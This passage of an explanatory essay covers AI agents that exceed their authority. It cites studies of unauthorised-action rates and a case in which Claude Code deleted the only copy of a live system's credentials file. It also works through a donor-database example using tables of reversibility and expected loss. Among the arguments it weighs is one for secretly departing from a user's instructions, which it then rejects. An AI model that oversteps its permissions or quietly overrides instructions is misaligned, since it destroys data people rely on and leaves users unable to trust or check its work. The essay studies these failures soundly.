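Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the researchers did not assign agents to ask, so the questions may not have caused the difference. Agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to see, for example. The simulated user also always knew what was allowed and refused anything else, which a novice could not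 do as reliably.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents are known to overstep, so the 19.2 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use. But they counted only the unauthorised actions on their lists and may have missed others. They also treated the user's limits as correct in every task, so an agent that secretly replaced the volunteer's merge with a better job would count as exceeding its authority, and the study can't show whether she would be better off. It does show that current agents often misjudge what they are allowed to do even when the description isn't mistaken, which is a reason not to give them general permission to improve on instructions.

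SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a study by Yubin Qu and colleagues in which excessive helpfulness caused harm. In their example, Claude Code did a cleanup job by deleting every file it could find, including the only copy of a credentials file for a live system.

Agents do better when they look up the limits before acting. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in companies, agents read something before acting in more than 99 per cent of 6,246 runs, but some opened protected records before looking up the policy, or at the same time. When they had gathered enough evidence before acting, the four strongest configurations decided correctly in 97 to 100 per cent of unauthorised cases. The agents' own behaviour determined which runs met that condition, so the figure doesn't prove that better evidence would fix the other runs. It does suggest that strong models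 can often recognise a limit once they have seen it.

### Stakes, reversibility and knowledge

The right response can differ from step to step within one job. It depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and who has the relevant knowledge.

| Step in the donor job | Can anyone undo it? | Who or what can settle the question? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
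| Choose the tone of the emails | Yes, until the agent sends them | The volunteer | Follow her wishes |
| Merge the Kowalskas in a working copy | Yes | The addresses, and perhaps the volunteer | Keep them apart for now and show her the addresses |
| Replace the merge with a repair of double entries | Yes, in a working copy | The payment records | Show her the evidence and propose the new job |
| Overwrite the original rows | No | The treasurer | Wait for the treasurer's answer |
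| Send a total that is probably wrong | No | The addresses and payment records | Hold that email and explain why |

Proceeding with disclosure is appropriate for the second step, because the volunteer can reverse it, but not for the last step. Refusing the whole job would be excessive in either case, because most donors have only one record and their totals may be correct.

A rough calculation shows how much time would be lost if the agent said nothing. Suppose the agent has seen that one Anna Kowalska lives in Leeds and the other in Hull, and estimates a 90 per cent chance that they are different people. As in the earlier calculation, a wrong merge takes an hour to fix and a missed duplicate takes ten minutes. Reading the agent's note takes the volunteer one minute.

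| What the agent does | What the volunteer does | Expected loss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Merges the records as told | – | 54 |
| Keeps them apart and says nothing | Never notices | 1 |
| Keeps them apart and says nothing | Notices both entries and merges them herself | 54 |
| Keeps them apart and shows her the addresses | Leaves them apart | 2 |
| Keeps them apart and shows her the addresses | Insists on merging them | 55 |

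If the user would accept the evidence, telling her is worth the extra minute as long as there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that she would otherwise find both entries and merge them. The best argument for secretly departing from her instructions is that saying nothing has the lower expected loss when she is likely to reject the evidence and unlikely to notice the change.

The calculation leaves out several disadvantages of secrecy. The volunteer may know that Anna moved to Hull, and an agent that says nothing will never find out. The volunteer will also still believe her false rule when she prepares next year's mailing. And once she discovers that the agent sometimes departs from her instructions, she has to check all its work, which she is poorly equipped to do.

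If she sees the addresses and still insists, the agent should consider who would bear the loss. Under Zhao and colleagues' standard, her answer would authorise the merge, and the agent can carry it out in the working copy, where somebody can still reverse it. But the email would give one donor a false total, leave another without one, and reveal something about a stranger's gift. The agent should hold that email, tell the volunteer it has done so, and suggest she ask the treasurer or the donors whether there are two Anna Kowalskas. Meanwhile, it can send the emails it has no reason to doubt.
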